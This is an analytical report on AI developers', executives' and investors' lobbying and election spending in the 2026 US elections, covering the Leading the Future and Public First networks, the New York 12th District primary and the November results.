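Continued membership in a trade association is weak evidence that a company agrees with any particular letter the group sends, because companies have other reasons to stay. In *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), TechNet, CCIA, ITI and SIIA asked a federal appeals court to set aside the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, arguing that the Pentagon had turned a contract dispute into a threat to the whole industry. A company that resigned over every letter it disliked would lose allies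 like these.

### What lobbying disclosures leave out

Companies that employ federal lobbyists must file quarterly reports under the Lobbying Disclosure Act. For 2024, the year of SB 1047, OpenAI disclosed about $1.8 million of federal lobbying, Anthropic about $0.7 million and Meta more than $24 million. These sums are weak evidence of who opposed safety rules, because each report gives one total for all subjects. Meta, for example, also lobbies on privacy, competition and children's use of social media.

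The reports list the issues and bills that lobbyists worked on, but not which side they took. If OpenAI's lobbyists asked for broader preemption in the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's for narrower, both companies could file the same entry, "H.R. 9925, provisions on state law". A mission-bound company that spends more on lobbying may therefore be working for or against stricter rules.

Federal totals mostly exclude state lobbying, but some companies choose an accounting method that includes it, which makes the totals hard to compare. California collects its own reports, which name bills but, like the federal reports, omit the company's position. Consultants who plan a campaign without contacting officials themselves do not have to register as federal lobbyists, nor do employees who spend less than a fifth of their time lobbying. An association reports its spending under its own name, so Meta's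 filings do not describe CCIA's work on Meta's behalf.

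## Who funded the AI election groups

Election filings disclose more than lobbying reports. They usually list the donor, the amount, the date and the candidate the group supported or opposed. But much of the money came from executives and investors personally, so a donation does not necessarily represent a developer's views.

### What each kind of group must disclose

Donors with an interest in AI used four kinds of group in the 2026 elections.

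| Kind of group | Who can give | What it can do | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super PAC | Individuals, companies and unions, without limit | Pay for its own adverts, but not give to candidates | Its donors, its payees and the candidates it backed or opposed |
| 501(c)(4) | The same, without limit | Mostly work on issues; some election work; give to super PACs | Usually not its donors |
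| Employee-funded PAC | A company's staff, up to $5,000 a year each | Give limited sums directly to candidates | Its donors and its gifts |
| State committee | Depends on the state | Work on state elections | Whatever state law requires, in state filings |

A donor can stay anonymous by giving to a super PAC through a 501(c)(4) nonprofit. If someone gives $1 million to the nonprofit and it passes the money on, the super PAC's report lists the nonprofit as the donor. Critics call such funding "dark money".

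Voters learn about spending sooner than about donors. According to PaidForPolitics' *Late money*, groups normally have 48 hours to report outside spending once it reaches $10,000. In the final 20 days of a campaign, the threshold drops to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours. Groups report their donors only monthly or quarterly for most of the year.

Federal contractors cannot legally give to super PACs. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all won Pentagon contracts in 2025, which may be one reason some developers kept their own money out of super PACs. The ban does not cover executives' personal money, and companies may find other ways to avoid it. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reports that the AI search company Perplexity, a government contractor, gave $100,000 to Leading the Future through a technically separate company called Perplex AI.

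### Leading the Future

Leading the Future started in August 2025 and announced it had $100 million to spend. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon*, reports that the group hoped to repeat the success of Fairshake, a super PAC that spent heavily in 2024 against politicians sceptical of cryptocurrency. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, was one of Fairshake's largest donors. Josh Vlasto, who runs Leading the Future with the Republican consultant Zac Moffatt, was also a spokesman for Fairshake.

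The lead super PAC passes most of its money to two others: Think Big, which focuses on Democratic candidates, and American Mission, which focuses on Republicans. The network also includes Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) that runs adverts on AI policy and doesn't disclose its donors. In October 2026 the network added a fourth super PAC, Building the Future, to support candidates who favour data centres.

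Three donors supplied almost all of Leading the Future's early money. The group's first filing, *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), lists receipts of $50.3 million from 15 August to 31 December 2025. Andreessen Horowitz's management company gave $25 million, Greg and Anna Brockman gave $12.5 million each, and Perplex AI gave $100,000. The rest was bank interest. The filing also lists the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, at $12.5 million each. Those entries divide the firm's gift between its partners, so adding up every line would count the $25 million twice.

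Andreessen Horowitz and its founders gave another $25 million in February 2026. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker built on federal filings, put the lead super PAC's total at $75.1 million in November 2026. The firm and its founders had given about two-thirds of that, and the Brockmans had given almost all the rest. The investor Ron Conway gave $500,000 to the network, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, gave to one of its arms.

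Citation Needed's combined figure for the network, $80.8 million, is probably too high. The donors it lists account for about $75.9 million, and the gap is close to a $5 million transfer from the lead super PAC to one of its arms, so that transfer may have been counted twice.

The network's own announcements are much further from the filings. Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, but its lead super PAC had reported $50.3 million by then. By April 2026, it had announced more than $140 million for itself and its affiliates, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. The larger totals probably include money for Build American AI, as well as unpaid pledges such as a second $25 million that the Brockmans reportedly withdrew. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) cites the filings as showing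 $125 million from the Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, but they show only $75 million from those donors.

By early November 2026, the lead super PAC had sent $20 million each to its arms Think Big and American Mission. It had also sent $3 million to American Mission Florida, a state committee, in the first quarter. The arms' filings make it hard to see what they bought. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes the nonprofit's May complaint to the Federal Election Commission, which alleges that each arm paid nearly all its money to a single company, set up shortly after the super PAC, to hide the real suppliers. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept, puts the payments through new Delaware companies at more than $30 million. The complaint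 is about suppliers, so it does not cast doubt on the list of donors.

### Public First Action and its super PACs

Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, founded Public First Action in November 2025 to counter Leading the Future. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) rather than a super PAC, but it funds three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats; Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans; and Public First, which gives mainly to the other two.

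Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift to the nonprofit Public First Action on 12 February, writing that "vast resources" had gone to opposing political groups. It gave another $20 million on 21 July. Anthropic then said that both gifts were only for public education and policy work, and that Public First Action could not use them to influence any federal, state or local election. The February announcement had not mentioned this restriction. In the spring, Transformer had described the restriction more narrowly, as a bar on influencing federal elections.

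Anthropic's leaders and staff gave their own money without that restriction. In May 2026, Dario Amodei gave the Public First super PAC $1 million that it could spend on campaigns, the Washington Examiner reported. Five other Anthropic employees together gave it about $2.15 million. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that the super PAC had raised $4.91 million by 30 September, so nearly two-thirds came from people at Anthropic.

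Four Anthropic employees gave $2.15 million between 8 and 11 June, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. On 12 June the Public First super PAC sent $2 million to Jobs and Democracy, which was then advertising for Alex Bores, the co-author of the RAISE Act, before his 23 June primary. Anthropic's company money was not available for that race, but the dates suggest that much of the employees' money was meant for it, and their money almost certainly helped pay for the advertising.

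Employees of other developers also gave. A Google DeepMind employee gave $250,000 to the Public First super PAC and an OpenAI employee gave it $5,000, while a Meta employee gave $50,000 to Jobs and Democracy, according to Transformer. The largest individual donor from outside the companies was Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, who gave $500,000 and said Leading the Future had motivated him.

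Most of the network's money comes from undisclosed donors. Public First Action said on 30 June that it had raised more than $80 million, and Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* reported that Anthropic had by then given only its first $20 million. That leaves roughly $60 million, though named donors may have given a few million of that directly to the super PACs. Carson said that employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X had donated, but did not name them or say how much they gave. Some of the undisclosed donors may also be Anthropic employees or investors, so the $40 million and the named employees' gifts are a minimum for the network's Anthropic-linked funding.

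The super PACs depended on these undisclosed donors. By early November, Public First Action had sent $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values and $1 million to Public First, according to Koltai's figures from federal filings. If the nonprofit obeyed Anthropic's restriction, all $24.3 million came from donors the public cannot identify. The super PACs also move money among themselves, so adding their totals would count some of it twice.

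Transformer finds it ironic that Public First Action, whose main demand is transparency from AI companies, hides most of its own donors. Leading the Future discloses nearly all the money behind its super PACs, although Build American AI is just as opaque as Public First Action. The criticism is fair, but the case for AI safety rules does not depend on who pays for the adverts.

### Does money for public education free other money for elections?

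Critics can object that Anthropic's restriction is meaningless because money is interchangeable. If Public First Action had planned to spend $20 million of other donors' money on public education, Anthropic's gift could have covered that work, and the nonprofit could have moved the $20 million to its super PACs without breaking the restriction. If it had planned to spend nothing on education, the gift would have paid for new work and freed no money for elections.

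The nonprofit's plans are not public, but its accounts suggest that it was not short of election money. In April 2026 Carson said that it had more than $50 million. At most $20 million of this was Anthropic's, so the nonprofit could use at least $30 million as it liked. By then it had given only about $5.5 million to its super PACs. It also did not need Anthropic's second gift to spend on the Bores campaign, since Anthropic announced that gift a month after the primary.

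Tax law provides a better version of the objection. A 501(c)(4) may take part in elections only if that isn't its primary activity, and many lawyers treat half of its spending as the limit. By that rule of thumb, a nonprofit with $60 million could spend just under $30 million on elections, or just under $50 million if it also received Anthropic's $40 million and spent that on education. The gifts therefore allowed more election spending, even though the nonprofit could not use them for it directly.

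By early November, however, Public First Action had sent $24.3 million to its own super PACs, below both limits. It had also given $500,000 to a super PAC outside the network that opposed a candidate in California, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), a tracker of the industry's political spending. These calculations are rough because the nonprofit's fundraising total is self-reported and it may have done election work that federal filings do not cover. They suggest that the gifts could have freed money for elections, but that the super PACs probably could have spent as much without them.

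Education and campaigning are also hard to tell apart. On the day Anthropic announced its first gift, Public First Action said it would advertise in support of Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator running for governor of Tennessee, according to The Spokesman-Review. Blackburn had led the effort to remove the moratorium on state AI laws from the 2025 budget bill. An advert that praises a candidate's record on AI without asking for votes may count legally as issue education, but it probably still helps the candidate. It is not known whose money paid for the Blackburn advertising.

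Leading the Future's network has used the same method. In May 2026 it endorsed 16 Republican state legislators and supported them through issue adverts from Build American AI, so it did not have to disclose what each endorsement cost.

Anthropic paid for a public campaign for stricter AI rules, including rules on itself, and announced the gifts under its own name. Its restriction meant that the recipient could not spend the money directly on defeating a politician, but Anthropic knew that the recipient ran super PACs and presented its first gift as an answer to rival political spending. The gifts are good evidence that Anthropic wanted political pressure for stronger rules, but weaker evidence that it wanted to stay out of elections.

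### Meta's committees

Meta put company money into election committees. Its two largest were the American Technology Excellence Project, with $45 million, and a California committee with $20 million. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* listed both as dormant on 22 June 2026. Meta also gave $1.37 million in February to the Forge the Future Project in Texas and funded Making Our Tomorrow in Illinois, which spent money on four races.

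The tracker had found only $1.9 million of spending by Meta's committees by that date, compared with the $65 million in the two dormant ones. Actual spending may have been higher, because some state groups report theirs in batches long afterwards. Federal totals miss most of this money, a serious omission because state legislatures passed all the American frontier safety laws now in force.

Meta's money is the easiest to attribute to a developer because the company gave it directly rather than through an outside investor or nonprofit. It is less clear what Meta wanted in return. A political fund can influence legislators without being spent if they expect that voting for a strict bill will bring adverts against them, but its existence alone does not show which bills Meta would have punished them for supporting.

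### Company money, executives' money and investors' money

Many accounts of the elections combine money from very different donors. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI developers, executives and investors before the midterms. That total is useful for the paper's argument about the power of wealthy donors, but much less useful for comparing developers, because it combines gifts to groups that campaigned against each other.

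A company's own donation is the best evidence of its position, because its management controls the money and its directors can stop the payment. An executive's personal donation shows what one of the company's leaders wants, but it does not commit the company. It still matters if founders' beliefs explain lobbying. An investor's donation is the weakest evidence, because investors have interests in many companies and may disagree with the people who run them.

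| Developer | Company money | Executives' and employees' own money | Investors' money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $40m to Public First Action, not for elections | Amodei $1m and five employees about $2.15m to the Public First super PAC; AnthroPAC | None established |
| OpenAI | None known | The Brockmans $25m to Leading the Future; an employee $5,000 to Public First | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders $50m to Leading the Future |
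| Meta | $65m in two committees, plus state spending | An employee $50,000 to Jobs and Democracy | None established |
| Google DeepMind | None known | An employee $250,000 to Public First | None established |
| xAI | None known | None established for either network | Andreessen Horowitz, as for OpenAI |
| Mistral | None known | None established for either network | Andreessen Horowitz, as for OpenAI |
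| Microsoft | None known | None established for either network | None established |

People misdescribe OpenAI's role more often than any other developer's. The company has made no known donation to Leading the Future, though the group is sometimes called OpenAI's super PAC. OpenAI says the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity (Rozen, 2026, *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation*). Andreessen Horowitz, which gave $50 million, has invested in OpenAI, but also in Mistral and xAI, so counting its money as OpenAI's would mean counting it as theirs too. By the same logic, Google's and Amazon's trade-group lobbying against SB 53 would count as Anthropic's, because both companies hold large stakes in Anthropic.

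The Brockmans' $25 million deserves more weight because Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president and a co-founder, and the couple supplied a third of the lead super PAC's money. The nonprofit that controls OpenAI had no legal authority over how they spent their own money. Their gift is good evidence of what one senior leader was willing to support, but not evidence that the OpenAI Foundation or the company's board agreed.

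By the same standard, Amodei's personal gift of $1 million does not turn Anthropic's restricted donation into campaign money, but it does show that he was willing to support candidates. Another Anthropic employee, the alignment researcher Jan Leike, gave $400,000 to Public First and further sums to the network's two party-focused super PACs.

Anthropic also has an employee-funded PAC, as many large companies do. It registered AnthroPAC with the Federal Election Commission on 3 April 2026, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reports that the PAC would give to candidates of both parties. Staff contribute voluntarily, but the PAC acts for the company, so its gifts are better evidence of Anthropic's political strategy than a researcher's private donation is. Even if 1,000 employees gave the maximum, the PAC would raise only $5 million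 in a year, a fifth of what the Brockmans gave.

These differences do not follow legal form. Anthropic and OpenAI are both mission-bound. Anthropic gave company money to the side that wanted stronger rules, while OpenAI is not known to have given any and its president financed the other side. Among the conventional developers, Meta set aside large sums for elections, but neither Google nor Microsoft is known to have given company money to either main network.

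### What the two networks want

Leading the Future and Public First both say they want federal rules on AI. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) found that both groups support some safeguards and agree on protecting children online, but disagree most about preemption.

Leading the Future wants one national framework for AI. When it started, it promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States in AI. It also opposes rules that would unduly delay AI development. It says much less about which duties a federal law should put on frontier developers.

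Public First's aims are more specific. Anthropic's February announcement listed four priorities that it said the group's allies would share: transparency about frontier models, a strong federal framework, export controls on AI chips, and rules aimed at AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. Under that framework, Congress should not preempt state laws unless it enacted stronger safeguards. Carson accepts preemption on similar terms, telling CNBC that if Washington produced a comprehensive federal approach, "preemption is a natural part of our constitutional order".

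Both networks could support a federal law that overrides state laws, but they disagree substantially about how strict it would have to be. Leading the Future might accept a law that required only a published safety framework. Public First would presumably reject such a law if it meant giving up the Illinois audits.

Vlasto denied that Leading the Future opposed state laws and pointed to its support for the RAISE Act as signed. But his network spent about $8 million against Bores, in large part because he had pushed for the stricter version that the legislature first passed. Leading the Future therefore accepted disclosure rules but fought a politician who wanted the state to judge whether a model was safe enough. Jack Clark of Anthropic had also criticised the stricter bill, and Anthropic employees later helped pay for the campaign to elect Bores, its author.

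The candidates each network backed are a better guide to its aims than its general statements. Leading the Future supported Andy Barr, a Republican Senate candidate in Kentucky who favours a federal law to stop states from making or enforcing their own AI rules. American Mission spent $260,000 in May 2026 to support Jay Obernolte, who had backed the moratorium and was about to publish his own preemption bill. Defending Our Values spent nearly $1 million to support Celeste Maloy, who helped outline the SAFE AI Act in November. That act would leave stronger state laws in place.

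Even so, the networks sometimes backed the same candidate. By mid-June 2026 Defending Our Values had spent about $808,000 to support Kevin Hern in Oklahoma's Republican Senate primary, and American Mission had spent about $221,000 on the same side. Both groups may have thought Hern agreed with them, or they may have wanted the goodwill of a likely winner.

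## What the election money bought

AI super PACs spent about $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats in 2026, according to Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White (cited in Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The total includes spending by Leading the Future, Public First and several smaller groups, but excludes state races. In the race for governor of Florida, for example, Leading the Future funded a PAC supporting the Republican Byron Donalds (WYSU 2026).

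Some accounts give much larger figures because they include the cryptocurrency industry's money. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. The super PACs spent $74.7 million on the losing side, but about $64 million of that was crypto money in one Ohio Senate race, so the figure is a poor measure of what AI money achieved.

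In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found from federal filings that the two main AI networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, mostly on races where the outcome was in doubt. That leaves about $28 million for their general-election spending and all spending by the smaller groups. By late October, only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

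The networks also divided their money differently between the parties. The table gives their spending up to July 2026, from Citation Needed's *Networks*.

| Spending to July 2026 | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting Democrats | $7.2m | $15.6m |
| Supporting Republicans | $9.3m | $4.7m |
| Opposing Democrats | $8.0m | None |
| Opposing Republicans | None | $0.1m |
| Total | $24.7m | $20.8m |

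Leading the Future spent $8 million against Democrats, almost exactly the amount it spent against Alex Bores. Up to July, then, it had opposed essentially one politician and spent the rest of its money supporting candidates.

### The New York 12th District primary

Bores was running to succeed Jerry Nadler in Congress, in a Manhattan district where the Democratic primary effectively decides the seat. Leading the Future made him its first target in November 2025 because of his work on the RAISE Act. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group, congratulated him and said the attacks would strengthen his reputation on AI safety.

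Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic arm, paid for its first advert against Bores in December. In January it spent $326,000 on a second, accusing him of making hundreds of thousands of dollars "building and selling the tech for ICE", the federal immigration enforcement agency, while working at the data company Palantir. Bores's campaign sent Think Big a letter calling the advert's statements false and defamatory, according to a news report reproduced by Longterm Wiki. The attack was odd because one of Palantir's founders had given money to one of Leading the Future's arms. It also focused on immigration, which Democratic primary voters cared about, rather than frontier AI.

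Public First entered the race in February with $450,000 in support of Bores, after Think Big had spent $1.1 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Other groups also supported him, including You Can Push Back, which the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen funds.

Bores's opponents used the support against him. Fortune (2026) reported that in a debate on 4 June, State Assemblymember Micah Lasher suggested Bores would be beholden to the big technology companies behind his campaign. Leading the Future made a similar argument in a statement quoted in The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*, saying it was standing against an "unprecedented effort" to prop Bores up. It also said that any claim that it opposed regulation was "flat wrong".

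Published totals for the race differ by millions of dollars, mainly because they count different groups.

| Source | Against Bores | For Bores | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | $4.2m | $5.5m | $9.7m | All AI super PACs, up to early June |
| Sledge | Not given | Not given | $21.3m | The two main networks |
| Stan | $8.1m | About $15m | About $23m | The two main networks |
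| Rogelberg | $8m | $19m | $27m | All AI super PACs |

The sources agree that Leading the Future spent a little over $8 million against Bores. Subtracting that from Sledge's total leaves about $13 million from Public First. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives a higher figure, $19 million, because it adds about $6 million from You Can Push Back and other groups. Stan's $15 million for Public First alone is probably too high, because the network had spent $15.6 million supporting Democrats everywhere by July, and about $1.6 million of that went to Valerie Foushee in North Carolina, according to Transformer's list of federal filings. That left at most $14 million for Bores.

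The best estimate is that $8 million was spent against Bores and $19 million for him, including about $13 million from Public First. Well over half of the $27 million total came in the last few weeks.

Lasher won on 23 June with 39 per cent of the vote. Bores came second and Jack Schlossberg a distant third. In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either. Like Bores, he had campaigned on AI safety, and Rogelberg reports that he pledged to pursue the same agenda on AI regulation. He later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

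Bores lost, as Leading the Future wanted, but its adverts may not have been the reason. Observers had expected Lasher to win, and Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor, had put $10 million behind him. AI groups also spent more than twice as much supporting Bores as opposing him. The result doesn't show whether the attacks were more effective per dollar, the support made Bores look bought, or none of the spending mattered much.

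Leading the Future got very little in policy terms for its $8 million, because it replaced one supporter of AI regulation with another. Public First spent more and also failed. Adam Kovacevich, founder of the trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that the network had wanted to be able to say it elected a champion of AI regulation. According to Bot Mutiny, Bores told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

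Rogelberg calls the race a proxy war between Anthropic and OpenAI. The description fits their people better than the companies, since OpenAI's president helped pay for the attacks and Anthropic's employees helped pay for the defence. Both companies are mission-bound, so the race is not evidence that the leaders of such companies share a view of regulation.

### The early primaries and Meta's state races

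The two networks mostly spent money in different races in the Texas primaries in March. Leading the Future's Republican arm, American Mission, spent about $748,000 supporting Chris Gober, who won his party's nomination. It also spent $511,000 on Jessica Steinmann and $579,000 on Tom Sell. Public First's arms supported the Republicans Carlos De La Cruz and Alexandra Mealer and the Democrat Colin Allred. No district appears on both networks' lists, so these races cannot be used to compare how effective their spending was.

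Totals for individual candidates also depend on which spending is counted. The Texas Tribune (2026) gives $372,000 for Gober, about half the total in the filings, because it counted only the cost of broadcasting one advert.

In North Carolina, Public First spent $1.6 million to support Foushee, nearly all of it within five days in February. This was the group's largest early commitment. In the state's 1st District, American Mission spent $509,000 to help Laurie Buckhout win the Republican nomination.

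Leading the Future clearly failed in Illinois, where Think Big reported spending about $1.4 million to support Jesse Jackson Jr., a former congressman who lost his bid to return to the House. The true sum may be closer to $840,000, because the filings include two identical entries of $555,568 on the same day, one of which could be a duplicate. The filings show the same pattern of identical entries for Melissa Bean, another former member of Congress, for whom Think Big reported spending about $1.1 million.

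Meta spent little, mostly on state races in Texas and Illinois. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* had found $1.9 million of Meta's spending by June, less than a quarter of what Leading the Future spent against Bores. If Meta hoped to discourage the Illinois legislature from regulating frontier developers, it failed, because the state enacted its audit law that summer. But Meta may have had other aims, since state legislators also decide on issues such as data centres and children's use of social media.

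### The November results

In the general election, Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, than on any other candidate. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Stan puts the spending by two super PACs linked to Leading the Future at $4.8 million, while White counts nearly $4.1 million of AI money, including some spent in Graham's primary runoff. White published her figure the morning after the election, so it may leave out the last spending reports.

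The table shows how candidates fared in this and other races where AI groups spent money. The figures are White's, except for the higher South Carolina estimate.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.1m–$4.8m for Graham | Graham lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Buckhout in the primary; Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |
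| Colorado, 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against the Republican Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for the Republican Rhett Marques in the primary | Marques lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for the Republican Pete Ricketts in the primary | Ricketts won |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1m for the Republican Mike Rogers | Rogers lost |
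| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for the Republican Susan Collins | Collins lost |

Guardrails Alliance describes itself as a group of workers and activists who want stronger AI regulation. Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group.

Party explains these results better than AI policy does. Hashim (2026) reports in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Democrats won by a huge margin nationally, with possibly 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. Stan, citing a *Fortune* tally of the closest races, reports that most Republicans backed by either side of the AI fight lost. Public First opposed a Republican who lost in Colorado and supported one who lost in Alabama.

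It is hard to say how much voters cared about AI. In the spring and early summer it was a minor issue for most of them. Rogelberg cites research by the polling firm Blue Rose that ranked it 29th of 39 issues, though its importance had grown the fastest. By November, 56 per cent of voters in a poll cited in *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, though more named corruption and the cost of living. The two results are not directly comparable, and the later question included data centres, which voters may dislike because of electricity bills. Hashim thinks that AI did not decide most people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

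### The networks' claims and the trouble with win rates

In March, Public First and Leading the Future each gave Transformer polling on the Bores race. *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reported that Public First's polling showed Bores ahead and Leading the Future's did not. Both groups thought their adverts were working. Polls like these are weak evidence, because a group can commission several and release only the most favourable.

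After the November elections, Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". That fairly describes Leading the Future's loss in South Carolina, but it doesn't show that Public First caused that loss. Public First had also backed Republicans who lost, and the candidate it spent the most on had lost in June. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

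A network's win rate can greatly overstate its success, because many of the candidates it supports would probably have won without its help. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that AI groups usually support incumbents, who nearly always win.

A network can have a high win rate without winning any race where money might have changed the result. If it spends $500,000 (about what Think Big spent to support the New York congressman Joseph Morelle in his primary) on each of nine safe candidates, and $4.8 million on one candidate who loses a close race, its win rate is 90 per cent. But it has spent 52 per cent of its $9.3 million on the loser. Leading the Future's general-election spending was similar. It spent about $10 million in all and lost its one competitive race, in South Carolina.

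The crypto network Fairshake, on which Leading the Future modelled itself, shows the same problem with real totals. Fairshake claimed to have backed winners in 86 of 93 races. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, and that about half its money had supported losers.

Primary wins can mislead in another way. Buckhout and Marques both counted as successes in the spring, and neither will sit in Congress.

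Money given to a safe candidate can still buy goodwill in the next Congress. Leading the Future spent $200,000 supporting Representative Nathaniel Moran, a sponsor of the bill to require shutdown mechanisms for powerful AI systems. Hashim and Irwin see this as a departure from the group's original mission, and it was one if the aim was to elect opponents of regulation. It makes more sense as an attempt to stay on good terms with a congressman who was going to win anyway. In that case, the group's win rate would measure how many winners it had helped, but not whether any of them changed their views.

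### Adverts that did not mention AI

Many of the adverts would have given voters no idea that AI policy was at stake. Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that each network paid for opposite messages in different districts. In Utah, Think Big praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat, for having "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's political movement, while in Texas, American Mission called Gober a "MAGA warrior". Public First's two party arms also ran adverts that sounded friendly to Trump for Republicans and critical of him for Democrats.

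The Gober advert came closest to mentioning AI policy when it praised his support for technology investment in Texas to "defeat China". Voters could hardly have learned from it that the sponsor wanted Congress to override state AI laws.

The networks presumably left AI out of their adverts because other messages won more votes. A group can still gain from an advert that doesn't mention AI, because the candidate knows who paid for it even if the voters don't. But a win helped by such adverts is no evidence that voters support the sponsor's policy. This applies to both sides, so Public First cannot treat a victory for one of its candidates as a vote for stricter AI rules unless the candidate campaigned on them.

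### Lawmakers whom neither network attacked

The money may have had its largest effect on politicians the adverts never mentioned. Molly White argued in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that one junior member of Congress would have little influence on AI law, and that a major purpose of the spending was to send a message to other candidates. Kovacevich agrees, and thinks Leading the Future was warning politicians not to lead a push for regulation without the industry, while Public First was promising to support those who did. In October, Public First gave another $3 million to a super PAC backing Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, which fits that account.

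Bores called the spending against him an attempt at intimidation. Before the primary, he wrote that a victory would show other leaders they could campaign on AI and survive (Bores, 2026). By that reasoning, his defeat should have frightened them.

There is little sign that the candidate's defeat deterred other lawmakers from regulating AI. In the month after he lost, Illinois enacted its audit law, and Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. By early December, members of Congress had proposed three bills stricter than any under consideration in the spring. One of their sponsors, Adam Schiff, had little to fear because he does not face voters again until 2030, but every member of the House has to run again in 2028.

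The RAISE Act is a more plausible case of deterrence. Leading the Future announced its $100 million in August 2025 and named Bores as a target in November, and in December New York's legislators agreed to weaken the act. Fear of the super PAC could have contributed. But trade associations had been lobbying against the bill for months, and Governor Hochul could have vetoed it, so legislators had good reason to compromise even without that threat.

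The election spending may have deterred some legislators even though stricter bills appeared in late 2026. A legislator who quietly decides not to sponsor a bill leaves no record, and without the spending there might have been more bills or stronger ones. Other events pushed lawmakers towards regulation that year, including a series of incidents with AI systems and growing public hostility to data centres, and these could have hidden a deterrent effect.

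Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's super PACs less after November. That seems likely, though Leading the Future still had just over $20 million in the bank. Votes in the next Congress will provide better evidence, especially if members a network supported vote differently on preemption from similar members it ignored. Even then, the money might not be the cause, because both networks tended to choose candidates who already agreed with them.

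## Who decided inside the companies

Available accounts from inside OpenAI describe executives deciding which bills to support and employees objecting to their decisions. Much less is known about how Anthropic decided. A mission-bound structure would clearly have affected lobbying if directors, or the nonprofit or trustees who choose them, had told managers which bills to support, but the OpenAI accounts do not describe this.

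### How OpenAI's executives helped start Leading the Future

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, was one of several people who advised on creating the Leading the Future network in 2025, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. OpenAI confirms that the network's founders consulted Lehane but says he is not currently involved. The article adds that people in AI policy circles think Lehane picked Josh Vlasto to co-lead the network. Neither OpenAI nor the network denied this when asked, which is weak evidence that it is true.

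Lehane told *Wired* that he had advised Greg Brockman on his political spending only "in a very general way". It is unclear whether he did so as an OpenAI executive or as a private adviser, but the distinction may not matter much, because the network and OpenAI both sought changes that would have weakened state safety laws. The network, which started in August 2025, wanted one national rulebook. That month, Lehane was asking Governor Newsom, on OpenAI's behalf, to let federal or European commitments satisfy California's rules.

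Brockman and his wife Anna gave the network $25 million, which OpenAI has consistently called a personal gift. Other OpenAI executives' donations support that description. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting* found that only a handful of them made political donations in 2025, mostly of a few thousand dollars. Sam Altman's largest were $7,000 and $6,600, both to Democratic committees. The Brockmans also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Donald Trump.

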